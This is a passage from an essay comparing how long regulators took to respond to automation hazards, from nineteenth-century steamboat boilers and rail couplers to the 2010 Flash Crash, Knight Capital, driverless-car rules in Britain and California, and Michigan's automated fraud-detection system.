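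An explosion on the *Helen McGregor* at Memphis killed perhaps sixty people in 1830. The Treasury then paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to find out why boilers burst. Its researchers blew up test boilers and showed that a slow rise in pressure could be as deadly as a sudden one. They also found that adding water to an overheated boiler lowered the pressure, contrary to the belief that the water would turn at once into explosive steam. In 1836 they recommended inspection, minimum standards and penalties. But few people on the rivers knew of the report, which had a separate printing of only 500 copies (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, 1994).

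The Senate passed a bill in January 1838, but the House resisted it. The House dropped its opposition after the *Moselle* exploded near Cincinnati in April, killing at least 150 people.

The 1838 law failed mostly because of how it set up inspection. Local federal judges appointed the inspectors, and the law gave inspectors no criteria for judging a boiler. An inspector's only income from the job was the $5 the owner paid him per inspection, so a strict inspector risked losing customers. Many inspections were perfunctory or fraudulent. Even an honest inspector would learn little by only looking at a boiler, because a weak plate can look sound until it is under pressure.

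Congress also relied on the courts. The law treated an explosion as evidence of negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, and exposed negligent employees to manslaughter charges. Few people sued, partly because many owners had too little money to be worth suing.

### What the second boiler law added

The 1852 law created a federal Steamboat Inspection Service, which the government paid for. Inspectors had to test each boiler once a year by filling it with water and raising the pressure to one and a half times its working level. They could order repairs at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. Owners had to fit a safety valve in a locked case, provide enough feed water, and use iron plates stamped with their quality.

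The figures below come from Langlois and colleagues' yearly rates and mileage for the western rivers, added up by period. A person-mile is one passenger or crew member travelling one mile.

| Period | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per year | Deaths per billion person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838, before either law | 63 | 735 | 92 | 246 |
| 1839–1852, under the first law | 151 | 1,557 | 111 | 92 |
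| 1853–1860, under the second law | 47 | 578 | 72 | 28 |

The death rate fell by more than 60% after both the failed law of 1838 and its 1852 replacement, but travel had been getting safer all along as mechanics improved engines and boilers. After allowing for that trend and for the age and crowding of the boats, Langlois and colleagues find no effect of the 1838 law and a clear effect of the 1852 law. Explosions per mile from 1853 to 1860 averaged 63% below what the earlier trend predicted, though the gap narrowed from 77% in 1853 to 42% in 1860.

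Other changes may explain some of that gap. Just before 1852, owners widely adopted a separate pump that kept feeding water to the boiler while a boat stood at the dock, where most explosions happened. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents also had 10,000 copies printed of a report that summarised the Franklin Institute's findings. The statistical test uses 36 yearly observations and can't fully separate the effects of these changes from those of the law.

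Langlois and colleagues were answering the historian John G. Burke, who in 1966 described an unregulated system that failed until Congress stepped in. They think federal research may have saved more lives than federal rules. Contemporaries saw a failure partly because more people died each year under the first law than before it. Each mile of travel had become safer, but traffic had grown so much that total deaths still rose. Western river traffic in 1852 was forty times its 1825 level.

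Accounts of the disasters that prompted the second law may also overstate the number of deaths. *Steamboat Act of 1852*, an encyclopedia entry, attributes more than 700 deaths to seven explosions in the eight months before the law passed. Langlois and colleagues' figures imply about 240 deaths on the western rivers in all of 1852, and 150 in 1851.

An inspection service can also make mistakes. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the Evans safety guard, a controversial device that the Treasury introduced on the rivers after 1852, as a failure.

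### Brakes and couplers

On American railways in the 1870s, workers had to stand between cars to join them by hand with a link and pin, while others stopped the train by turning hand brakes on top of the moving cars. Even in 1893, one trainman in nine was injured and one in 115 died, according to McDonald's *The Federal Railroad Safety Program* (1993). Coupling accounted for 44% of the casualties.

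By 1890, the railroad air brake and automatic coupler were about twenty years old. George Westinghouse patented his air brake in 1869, and Eli Janney patented an automatic coupler in 1873. Linda Hall Library's *The Transcontinental Railroad* reports that 2,211 locomotives and 7,224 cars in the United States had the automatic air brake by 1880. Lorenzo Coffin, a reformer from Iowa, persuaded his state to require safer equipment in 1890, but American Heritage reports that everyone ignored the law.

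Most railways opposed regulation because of the cost. The state laws changed some minds because they conflicted and trains crossed state lines. A company also gained little from a new coupler that didn't fit other companies' cars. By 1891, McDonald writes, almost everyone involved agreed that something had to happen.

The Safety Appliance Act of 1893 required automatic couplers, handholds, and enough power brakes on each train for the engineer to control its speed from the locomotive. Each violation carried a $100 fine. An employer could no longer argue that a worker hurt by illegal equipment had accepted the risk by staying in the job. The Interstate Commerce Commission, which Congress had created in 1887, set a standard height for the equipment within about three months. It could also grant delays, and it moved the deadline for brakes and couplers from January 1898 to August 1900.

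| Year | Trainmen | Killed while coupling, per 1,000 | Injured while coupling, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1893 | 179,636 | 1.7 | 49 |
| 1894 | 160,033 | 1.1 | 35 |
| 1900 | 191,198 | 1.0 | 20 |
| 1902 | 225,422 | 0.6 | 11 |
| 1908 | 281,645 | 0.7 | 11 |

The injury rate fell by more than a quarter in the first year, when the deadline was still far off. Some companies may have fitted the equipment early, but McDonald warns that accident reporting was unreliable, so part of the fall may not be real. The drop between 1900 and 1902 is better evidence of the law's effect because it followed the final deadline. According to a history from ASME, the American mechanical engineers' society, the law had an effect only in combination with decades of change within the industry.

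The Act also shifted control of a train's speed from several brakemen to one engineer. Congress required more automation because the steps people performed were the dangerous ones.

### Why some steps took longer than others

Legislators acted faster after one large disaster than after many scattered deaths. Couplers killed 310 trainmen in 1893, roughly twice as many people as the explosion of the steamboat *Moselle*, but the trainmen died one at a time across the whole country. The historian Louis Hunter, quoted by Langlois and colleagues, thought that people responded less to total losses than to the shock of single disasters near their homes. In Manchester, fever prompted the authorities to act when overwork alone had not, perhaps because it could spread beyond the mills. A physician there pointed out that the safety of the rich depended on the welfare of the poor. An insurer's underpayments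 would resemble the coupling injuries more than the explosions, because they would be spread across many separate cases.

Having a known remedy sped up the first law much less than one might expect. Congress waited 20 years after Janney patented his automatic coupler. The remedy mattered more for compliance, where trains had the shortest lag of the three cases. An inspector can see whether a car has an automatic coupler, but he needs honest records or a witness from inside the mill to know how long a child has worked.

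Having an existing agency also shortened the lag. In 1893 the Interstate Commerce Commission could start work at once, while the steamboat law of 1838 depended on judges who had other duties. But an agency can also lengthen the lag, as the commission did by granting long extensions.

Organised opposition explains some of the delay. Steamboat owners told the Treasury's investigators that explosions were none of the government's business. Owners later supported regulation when they stood to gain from it. Western steamboat owners backed a new inspection system if the government would pay for it, and they got Congress to drop the 1838 rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence. The railways wanted one federal standard to replace the many state ones.

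Congress took another 14 years to act on boilers after the Supreme Court had confirmed its power over navigation, so constitutional doubt explains only part of the delay. Many opponents objected that inspection interfered with private property, no matter who carried it out. The limits of federal power mattered more for the railways, where they slowed compliance. The 1893 Act applied only to interstate commerce, and companies and courts argued for years about which cars that included. Congress passed a second Act in 1903 to close the gap.

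Representation in Parliament may have mattered more for enforcement than for the first law. Parliament passed the 1802 Act with little opposition, although Manchester had no seat until 1832. It created the inspectors in 1833, the year after it reformed representation. That timing suggests a connection, but the reform gave votes to mill owners rather than to the children who worked in the mills.

### Cars, personal data and a radiation machine

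Later cases fit the table less well. Ford began selling the Model T in 1908, but Congress did not give the federal government general power to set safety standards for car design until 1966, a lag of 58 years. States had licensed drivers and limited speeds long before 1966, so the lag is much shorter for driving than for design.

Car travel was also becoming safer before the federal law. Langlois and colleagues reproduce National Safety Council figures showing that deaths per million vehicle-miles fell from 0.182 in 1923–1927 to 0.060 in 1957, or about 3.5% a year. The rate then barely improved for a decade, before falling by about 3.7% a year from 1967 to 1987. The law may have ended the stall, but roads, medicine and driving habits also changed. In the 1940s, car travel was about as deadly per mile as steamboat boilers had been a century earlier.

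The German state of Hesse passed the first data protection law in 1970, which shows that legislators can act on a worry before a disaster forces them to. The European Union adopted common rules in 1995, which each member state had to turn into national law, and stricter rules with heavy fines applied from 2018. The 23 years between the two sets of EU rules fall between the compliance lags for boilers and mills. The observation lag can't be dated in the same way, because the misuse of records has no single starting event like the boiler explosion on the *Washington*.

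Regulators responded much faster to faults in medical software, although this case involved correcting one product, while the others concern rules for an industry. Between 1985 and 1987 the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine, gave massive overdoses to six patients in the United States and Canada. Earlier models used hardware to block a dangerous beam. The Therac-25 relied on software for much of this protection, so the same program could set up an overdose and fail to stop it. The US Food and Drug Administration, which already regulated medical devices, declared the machine defective in May 1986, eleven months after the first accident. Another patient received an overdose in January 1987, before the manufacturer had completed its corrections.

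### How much the dates matter

Other reasonable choices of date change the totals a great deal.

| Case | Changed date | Total lag, years |
|---|---|---|
| Mills | End with the magistrates' local rule of 1784 | 5–14 |
| Boilers | End with the first federal law, in 1838 | 31 |
| Trains | Start with the air brake patent of 1869 | 31 |
| Trains | End in 1916, when Janney's coupler was the industry standard | 85 |

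The 1916 date comes from ASME's *#267 Janney Coupler*. The railway total varies most with the choice of start date because trains had run for decades before anyone had a good alternative to hand brakes. The count should start in 1831 to measure how long institutions took to deal with a hazard, but 1869 is better for measuring how long they took once they could deal with it. For the record of harm, the table uses 1871, when Senator Charles Sumner called for an inquiry into deaths on the railways, because coupling injuries have no obvious first case.

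Hutchins and Harrison argue that machinery in the mills took over a system of child labour that was already cruel. In 1801 an employer was sentenced to twelve months' hard labour for overworking his apprentices at embroidery, a trade that used little machinery. Part of the delay in regulating the mills therefore reflects how long Parliament took to care about poor children, which had little to do with the spread of spinning machines.

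Famous cases are also a biased sample. Historians write less about hazards that no government ever regulated, and including those would lengthen the typical lag. They also write less about hazards that an industry removed by itself, which would shorten it. For example, American railways had largely settled on a uniform track width by 1886, a year before the Interstate Commerce Commission was created, according to the Federal Railroad Administration's *Milestones in Railroad Safety*.

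None of the three machines automated all four functions. A steamboat's boiler supplied power, while an engineer read the gauges, judged the danger and decided whether to let off steam. Spinning machines and air brakes also took over physical execution. The table is therefore only a baseline, drawn from machines with a span of about one function.

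## Electronic trading and automated driving

Trading programs and driverless cars automate all four functions, and both were in commercial use before companies began to sell AI agents. They are therefore more like today's systems than boilers, spinning machines or train brakes were. American financial firms could release a new trading algorithm without a regulator's approval, but a company needs permission before it can carry passengers in driverless cars in California or Britain.

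| Function | A trading algorithm | A driverless car |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Reads prices, orders and trading volume from an exchange's data feed | Detects vehicles, people and lane markings with cameras, radar and laser sensors |
| Prediction | Estimates where the price will go next, or how much the market can absorb | Estimates where each vehicle and person will be in a few seconds |
| Decision support | Chooses what to buy or sell, how much and at what price | Chooses a path and a speed |
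| Execution | Sends the order | Steers, brakes and accelerates |

A fund manager sets how much a trading algorithm should sell, and staff at a remote centre can send guidance to a car that gets stuck, but nobody approves each order or each turn of the wheel. A fact sheet from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC, 2010), which regulates share trading, described a market in which computers routed most orders in milliseconds. It cited one estimate that high-frequency trading made up more than half of American share volume.

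A trading firm can't have a person approve each trade without losing the speed it is paying for, and a car can't wait for approval to brake. People therefore oversee these systems by setting limits in advance, using automatic stops, and reading records afterwards. An insurer, by contrast, can restore a manager's review of repair estimates before payment.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

In the Flash Crash, on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered in a little over half an hour. The crash began in the market for E-mini futures, contracts whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), investigated it together. *The Flash Crash* (2017), by Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, quotes at length from their joint staff report, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*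 (2010).

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund group started a program to sell 75,000 contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, as a hedge for shares it owned. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

A human seller who watches the price will usually slow down when buyers disappear. This program followed trading volume, which can rise even when no new long-term buyers arrive. It sold about 35,000 contracts in thirteen minutes, or roughly 2,700 a minute. Because its target was 9% of volume, that rate implies a market trading about 30,000 contracts a minute. If other traders had then doubled the volume by passing the same contracts back and forth, the program would have aimed to sell 5,400 a minute.

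By 2:45:28, buy orders for fewer than 1,050 contracts remained, less than 1% of the number at the start of the day. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then paused E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no trades could take place. When trading resumed, the price stabilised and soon began to recover.

Individual shares had no pause that applied on every exchange at once, and many kept falling after the futures had begun to recover. Between 2:40 and 3:00 p.m., investors made more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 securities, at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels. The market-wide circuit breakers, which stop all share trading after a very large fall, did not trigger.

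The same selling pressure reached E-mini futures and shares at about the same time, and E-minis, which had a suitable automatic pause, recovered first. The comparison is imperfect because E-minis trade in one place and shares trade on many competing exchanges. But the adaptation window that afternoon was about thirteen minutes, so only a safeguard already in place could act within it.

### What the fast traders did

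High-frequency traders were an obvious possible cause of the crash, so Kirilenko and colleagues studied how they behaved. They used records of every E-mini trade from 3 to 6 May, which identified the buying and selling accounts. They looked for accounts that bought and sold all day but held little at any time, and classed the 16 most active as High Frequency Traders. In the three days before the crash, these 16 made up 34% of trading volume in a market with more than 15,000 accounts.

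The researchers then compared, second by second, how the traders' holdings moved with the price. While the price was falling on 6 May, this relationship changed for the slower market makers but did not change significantly for the fast traders. The fast traders never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could not absorb an order for 75,000.

This doesn't rule out that they contributed to the fall. Shortly before the pause, they aggressively sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further. On ordinary days, they were also good at trading just before prices changed. They normally made 34% of the purchases made immediately at the asking price, but 58% of those among the last 100 contracts before the price rose. Kirilenko and colleagues draw no causal conclusion from the link between holdings and prices, since each affects the other.

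The finding suggests that licensing trading algorithms one by one could miss the risk of such a crash. A regulator who had tested the 16 fast traders' programs on 5 May would have seen much the same behaviour as during the crash. The harm came from the interaction between ordinary programs and an unusually large order with no price limit. Testing the selling program might have revealed the missing limit, but the tester would have needed to simulate the other traders to see how much it mattered.

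### From 35 days to four and a half years

| Date | Event | Days after the crash |
|---|---|---|
| 18 May 2010 | SEC and CFTC staff publish a preliminary report | 12 |
| 26 May 2010 | SEC proposes a consolidated audit trail | 20 |
| 10 June 2010 | SEC approves pauses for single shares in the S&P 500 | 35 |
| 10 September 2010 | SEC extends the pauses to the Russell 1000 shares and some funds | 127 |
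| 30 September 2010 | SEC and CFTC staff complete the joint report | 147 |
| 3 November 2010 | SEC adopts the market access rule | 181 |
| 31 May 2012 | SEC approves price bands | 756 |
| 11 July 2012 | SEC orders the audit trail | 797 |
| 1 August 2012 | Knight Capital sends millions of mistaken orders | 818 |
| 19 November 2014 | SEC adopts the systems rule, Regulation SCI | 1,658 |

The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* lists the joint report under 30 September, and Schapiro and Gensler (2010) announced it on 1 October in *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler*, but the one-day difference is trivial here.

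Under the first circuit breakers for single shares, every American exchange had to stop trading a share for five minutes if its price moved by 10% or more within five minutes. The exchanges wrote the rules after SEC chair Mary Schapiro called their leaders to a meeting. When the SEC approved the rules in June 2010, it expected the exchanges to start applying them as early as the next day. The rules began as a trial on S&P 500 shares, and in September the SEC (2010) approved extending them to the Russell 1000 index and certain exchange-traded funds.

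The SEC approved these pauses 112 days before the joint report appeared, without waiting for a full explanation of the crash. A stop rule needs only a number to watch, an organisation that can halt the process and an authority that can require the halt, and all three existed in May 2010. Measured as it was for the boilers and the mills, the response lag was 35 days, compared with 18 to 22 years in the historical cases. Compliance could begin almost at once.

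That comparison favors the SEC in one respect, because it counts from the crash, when high-frequency trading was already a huge part of the market. Counting from deployment would add years, but the spread of trading algorithms has no obvious start date.

Some brokers let customers send orders straight to an exchange under the broker's identity, without checking them first. The SEC's market access rule banned this "naked" access and required automatic risk controls before an order reached the market. Schapiro compared the practice to "giving your car keys to a friend who doesn't have a license". The broker was already legally responsible for all trading under its identity, so the rule mainly added a duty to control that trading. With limited exceptions, the broker had to keep direct and exclusive control of the safeguards, so it could not just rely on a customer's assurances.

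WilmerHale's *A Return to Modesty* (2010), a law firm's briefing, dates the proposal to 26 January 2010, 100 days before the crash. The rule should therefore not be counted as a response that took 181 days, though the crash may have helped get it adopted. Histories of regulation that pair each disaster with the next rule will often contain this mistake.

The price bands took longer to introduce. They prevent trades outside a range around a share's recent price, whereas the 2010 pauses began only after the price had moved. Davis Polk's *SEC Approves “Limit Up-Limit Down” Plan and Tighter Circuit Breakers* gives a planned start of 4 February 2013, almost three years after the crash. In the meantime, the pauses gave investors cruder protection, and regulators could watch how they worked before replacing them.

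### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

Knight Capital was a large American broker. One of its programs, a router, sent customers' orders to the markets. This account of Knight's failure comes from the SEC (2013), which investigated it.

In 2005 Knight moved a section of the router's code and broke a function that was still in the software but no longer meant to be used. In late July 2012 the firm installed new code incorrectly while preparing for a new program at the New York Stock Exchange. When the market opened on 1 August, some orders triggered the broken function, and the router kept sending more orders because it could no longer detect when an order had been filled.

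In 45 minutes, the router sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 customer orders, or about 19,000 for each. Knight traded over 397 million shares and built up unwanted positions worth several billion dollars. It eventually lost more than $460 million.

Before the market opened, an internal system at Knight had sent a group of staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and identified an error. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them that day because no one had the job of reading them and stopping the router.

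Knight's router lacked a basic control, an adequate check of outgoing orders against incoming ones. Such a check could have caught the fault even if nobody knew about the code from 2005. The account that received the trades was also not linked to the automatic limits on the firm's overall exposure. The new single-share pauses were no substitute, because they are triggered by the price of one share at a time, and the danger to Knight was the total position it was building.

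This was a failure of compliance as much as of rules. The SEC had adopted the market access rule 637 days earlier, and brokers had to comply within six months of its taking effect. Knight had reviewed its controls, but the SEC found that the review largely listed existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It gave too little attention to what would happen if the router malfunctioned. A regulator that asked only whether Knight had reviewed its controls would have been told, correctly, that it had, and would not have learned about this gap.

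The SEC settled with Knight 441 days after the incident, in the agency's first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of its loss from the incident, without admitting or denying the findings. Because Knight bore most of the cost of its own mistake, the chain model would predict that it had good reason to keep a check on the router. Its failure to do so suggests that liability works only when a firm notices the risk.

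The SEC proposed a systems rule, Regulation SCI, in March 2013 and adopted it in November 2014, 840 days after Knight's loss. It requires exchanges and other important market systems to test their technology, plan for failures and report them. But according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*, the proposal applied to brokers only if they ran trading venues above certain thresholds. Operating an order router like Knight's would not bring a broker under it.

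### A database with 29 owners

Regulators reconstructing the Flash Crash had good records for the futures market. All E-mini trading took place on one exchange, which gave the CFTC data that identified both accounts in every trade. An early version of Kirilenko and colleagues' analysis contributed to the joint report. For shares, each exchange kept its own records under its own requirements, so regulators had to collect and merge large amounts of data from different places.

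The consolidated audit trail was meant to fix this by recording every order for exchange-listed shares and share options from start to finish, including changes and cancellations. The SEC (2012) dates the proposal to 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash. The agency therefore knew almost at once what it could not see, which made the observation lag very short.

When the SEC ordered the audit trail in July 2012, it gave the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, 270 days from the rule's publication to submit a plan. Once the SEC approved the plan, the exchanges would have a year to start reporting, most brokers two years, and some small brokers three.

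The SEC approved the plan on 15 November 2016, according to its *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving an Amendment* (2026). That was more than four years after the 2012 order. Under the 2012 timetable, the last small brokers would have started reporting by late 2019, but the SEC was still setting deadlines in May 2020. It reduced the fees the exchanges could recover from brokers if the exchanges missed those deadlines. The exchanges completed the system about a decade after the 2012 order.

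On a strict count, the response lag was 797 days and the compliance lag was about ten years, which falls between those for train brakes and steamboat boilers in the nineteenth century. The same regulator responded to the same crash within weeks on another measure.

Much of the trouble came from the number of parties who had to agree and pay. National Law Review's *Letting the CAT in* counts 29 owners (exchanges and FINRA), who had to build one system together and share its costs among themselves and the brokers who report to it. They proposed, withdrew and refiled several funding schemes after 2016. The SEC approved one in September 2023, but a federal appeals court struck down the approval in July 2025. The court objected that the SEC had not explained why exchanges could pass their share on to brokers, and had left the actual costs out of its economic analysis. It did not reject the formula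 for sharing costs.

In March 2026 the SEC approved a temporary replacement that allows nobody to bill brokers for the system after 31 March 2028. The exchanges' joint company had warned that it might not be able to continue without a workable funding model. The American Securities Association and the trading firm Citadel Securities are challenging an SEC order in the same appeals court. SIFMA, the industry's main trade body, asked to support them in its *Motion for Leave to File Brief of Amicus Curiae* (2026).

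By August 2026 the SEC was considering taking direct control of the Consolidated Audit Trail, a "controversial database" (Doherty, 2026, *SEC weighs direct funding of Consolidated Audit Trail*). On 20 November it formally proposed to do so by repealing the 2012 rule, collecting substantially the same information itself and paying the costs from congressional appropriations (SEC, 2026). Annual operating costs had reached nearly $250 million before recent changes cut them by more than $100 million. The SEC has also permanently ended the reporting of personally identifiable information.

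The audit trail is working and regulators rely on it, but more than sixteen years after the crash they have not settled who should run it or pay for it. Some of the delay was probably worthwhile. A database of every order in the American share market raises serious privacy and security questions, and building one in 35 days would have been reckless.

### Britain assigns responsibility first

Governments have long licensed drivers, so a driverless car immediately raises the questions of who holds the licence and who is to blame for a crash. Trading law already answered such questions by holding brokers responsible for any trades made under their names.

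The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 settles the question before driverless cars are in wide use. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, two official law reform bodies, began reviewing the subject in 2018 and reported in January 2022. The Act became law on 20 May 2024.

Under the Act, a vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and no individual is monitoring it or its surroundings with a view to immediate intervention. This is close to a legal definition of a span of four, where perception, prediction, decision and execution are all automated. A car that steers itself while a person watches the road, ready to intervene, does not meet the definition, however good its software is.

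The Act divides the driver's old responsibilities among several parties.

| Party | Responsibility |
|---|---|
| Authorised self-driving entity, such as the manufacturer or software developer | How the car drives while it is driving itself |
| User-in-charge, a person in the car who can take over | Insurance, the condition of the car, and driving after a proper request to take over |
| Licensed operator | Journeys on which there is no user-in-charge |
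| Insurer, under an earlier Act of 2018 | Compensating victims first, then recovering money from whoever was at fault |

A user-in-charge is generally immune from prosecution for the way the car drives itself. This removes the problem of the nominal supervisor, whom the law blames for a machine's mistake that nobody could reasonably expect him to catch. The capsule experiment showed how easily even warned and trained supervisors miss a rare fault.

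The government may authorise a vehicle only if it can drive safely and legally without human monitoring. The government must write safety principles that aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Regulators can suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and companies commit an offence if they give false safety information or withhold information the law requires. Inspectors can investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame.

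Most of this depends on detailed regulations, which the government planned to have in place in the second half of 2027. In June 2025 it brought forward small commercial pilots of taxi-like and bus-like services to the spring of 2026. If the regulations arrive on schedule, Britain will have taken about nine years from the start of the review to the full system. That is not quick, but Britain avoids a long adaptation lag because it started early.

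It won't be clear whether the lag is actually zero until the rules are in use. British courts have not yet had to decide how to treat a car's request for a human to take over when it came two seconds before a collision. If driverless cars turn out to be safer than human drivers, Britain will also have delayed some of that benefit while it prepared the rules.

### How California stopped Cruise

California licenses driverless cars in stages. Its Department of Motor Vehicles issues separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and commercial deployment. A company also needs permission from the state's Public Utilities Commission to charge passengers. On 10 August 2023, the commission allowed Cruise and Waymo to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour.

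Less than eight weeks later, on 2 October, a car with a human driver struck a pedestrian in the city and threw her into the path of a Cruise vehicle. The Cruise vehicle hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

A later engineering review found that the software had mistaken the collision for a side impact. Pulling over is a sensible response to a side impact, so the decision followed reasonably from the perception error. The car then moved automatically, with no person involved who might have looked under it first.

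The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. It found that the vehicles were not safe for public operation and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The department said Cruise had first shown it video that ended at the initial stop, and that it received footage of the second movement later. Cruise disputed this. A law firm it hired found that employees had tried to play the full video for officials over a poor internet connection but had not told them about the dragging.

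Two days after the suspension, Cruise stopped its driverless service across the United States, including in places where California's regulator had no authority. Cruise's owner, General Motors, ended funding for the robotaxi business in December 2024.

The DMV could act quickly because Cruise needed a permit to operate and the department could withdraw it. But the permit did not let officials see what the car had done. Cruise held the recording, and some of the 22 days passed before officials had seen all of it. A licensing agency that depends on the licence holder for evidence is slow to learn when it should suspend a licence, even though it can do so quickly.

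### Crash reports and uneven rules

The US federal government created a shared record of driverless crashes much faster than one of share trades. In June 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration ordered manufacturers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or the more limited systems that assist a human driver. A first report on the most serious crashes was due within a day. The agency used its existing power to investigate defects, so it didn't need a new Act of Congress. It relaxed some of the requirements in 2025, including the one-day deadline.

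The order helped expose Cruise's handling of the crash. In September 2024 the company agreed to pay $1.5 million because its reports to the federal agency left out the dragging. In November it admitted to prosecutors that it had submitted a false report and accepted a $500,000 fine.

A crash report is a far simpler record than an audit trail. A limited number of companies each send one agency a description of a rare event, without having to build a shared system. But the reports are also less informative. They don't include the miles each fleet has driven, so a rise in crashes could mean that the cars are getting worse or only that more of them are on the road.

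Federal law does not require a licence for driverless software. Manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards, and the federal agency can order a recall if it finds a defect. States mostly decide whether driverless vehicles may operate. For years, Texas allowed driverless services without a specific state permit, but in 2025 it passed a law requiring authorisation for commercial ones.

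Even under California's permits, when a driverless car made an illegal turn, the police had no driver to ticket. A state law passed in 2024 lets officers issue a notice of noncompliance to the company instead, starting in July 2026. By then, companies had been carrying paying passengers in driverless cars in the state for several years. Waymo alone reported more than 250,000 paid rides a week across all its cities in April 2025. That figure is well over a year old, and the service was growing quickly at the time.

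### Span, licensing or visibility

In both fields, a simple stop followed a serious event within weeks, after 35 days in share trading and 22 days in Cruise's case. The span of automation can't explain why other changes took so much longer, because the machines performed all four functions in every case. The same crash on the same markets led to both the quick trading pauses and the slower audit trail.

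Automating the steps together shortens the time available to respond to an error. With no person between the steps, an error could spread through a market in 13 minutes or cost a broker hundreds of millions of dollars in 45 minutes. The stop rules that regulators write afterwards mainly help with the next event. Very short cycle times also contribute, and neither field offers a comparison that would separate their effect from that of automating the steps together, since few customers would want a slow trading program.

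How quickly automated systems spread seems to have had little effect on how soon regulators could stop them. Trading algorithms dominated a national market while driverless taxis were still confined to a few cities, yet regulators took about the same time to stop each. Two cases can't establish much, but a regulator evidently can act quickly even after a technology has spread widely.

Authorities can stop machines quickly without having licensed them first. The SEC had never approved the trading algorithms, but it regulated the exchanges through which every share order on those markets had to pass, and this was enough for a quick stop. Arizona had welcomed driverless tests with very light rules, but its governor suspended Uber's tests eight days after one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian in March 2018. Some authority over a point that the machine must pass through appears to matter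 more than a licence for the machine.

Licensing changed the order of events. Britain assigned responsibility before most people could ride in a driverless car, and California could restrict one company without closing the roads to the others. But the regulators had an easier task because cars can kill people, which made requiring permission hard to oppose, and because a fleet has to grow city by city. Licensing might have achieved less with software that thousands of firms could install in the same month.

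Both regulators probably started quickly in part because the harm was easy to see. Prices of a few cents appeared on traders' screens within minutes, and nobody could dispute the injuries of the woman in San Francisco. If a trading program had instead cost each pensioner a dollar a year, there would have been no specific date from which to measure the SEC's response. Visibility doesn't explain the long delay over the audit trail, however, because the SEC had seen the need for it within 20 days.

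The number of parties that had to agree better explains why some changes were slow. An exchange can halt trading in a share on its own machines once the SEC approves the rule. For the audit trail, 29 owners and the brokers had to accept a design and its cost, and for the British Act, Parliament had to redistribute the duties of every driver, manufacturer and insurer. Feigenbaum and Gross's history of the telephone exchanges is consistent with this explanation.

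These stops also caused little trouble for almost everyone except the companies concerned. Investors can wait five minutes to sell a share, and San Francisco's passengers had other taxis. An agency that has dismissed its staff and depends on one automated system to pay people's rent would find it much harder to switch that system off.

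## Benefit agencies that automated detection, decision and collection

Benefit agencies handle large numbers of similar cases under detailed rules, so governments automated them early. When an agency wrongly demands money, most of the people who bear the loss are poor, and they can't switch to another agency.

*From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) uses the Dutch student grants office to show how computers changed who holds power in an agency. At first the office was a street-level bureaucracy, in which officials knew the applicants and decided each case. They once gave a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department turned down students he saw arriving by car. The office began to use computers in the mid-1960s and gradually became a screen-level bureaucracy. By the early 1980s, staff mostly pressed a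 button to accept the decision the computer proposed. After a new law in 1986, the computer decided without them, and an official assessed an application only if the student objected. By around 2000, students increasingly entered their own data, and the office was becoming a system-level bureaucracy, whose staff build and maintain systems instead of handling individual cases.

The people who designed the software gained the power to interpret the rules. A designer has to turn a vague legal term into a condition that a computer can test, and that choice applies to every applicant. The designers of the student grants system interpreted the rules on travel expenses in a way that an administrative court later rejected.

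Legal controls still targeted officials. Superiors signed decisions, lawyers checked files and courts heard appeals, all one case at a time. Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliaments or auditors to review how software applies the law, and agencies to publish their decision trees. They also wanted hardship clauses for people whom the rules don't fit.

They also thought automation had improved the application of the law, since a computer can't look out of the window to see which applicants came by car. They cite research in comparable agencies by Groothuis and Svensson, who found that the legal quality of decisions improved strongly when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too much. If that holds generally, automating more steps together could improve decisions, and the main concern would be partial automation.

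### How MiDAS found fraud

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency automated fraud decisions in October 2013 with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS). The agency was short of money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

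The table follows the description in the December 2020 ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. The details on wages come from the agency's later reviews.

| Function | What happened in a fully automatic case |
|---|---|
| Perception | MiDAS compared the wages employers reported with the benefits people had claimed |
| Prediction | Where there were no weekly figures, a quarter's wages were spread evenly over its weeks |
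| Decision support | MiDAS found intentional fraud if the person didn't answer a questionnaire in time, or chose certain answers |
| Execution | MiDAS sent notices and demands for payment, and triggered the seizure of tax refunds |

Spreading wages evenly creates false discrepancies. Suppose a man earns $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, loses his job, and claims benefits for the other eight. Over 13 weeks his wages average $500 a week, so he appears to have worked in every week he claimed.

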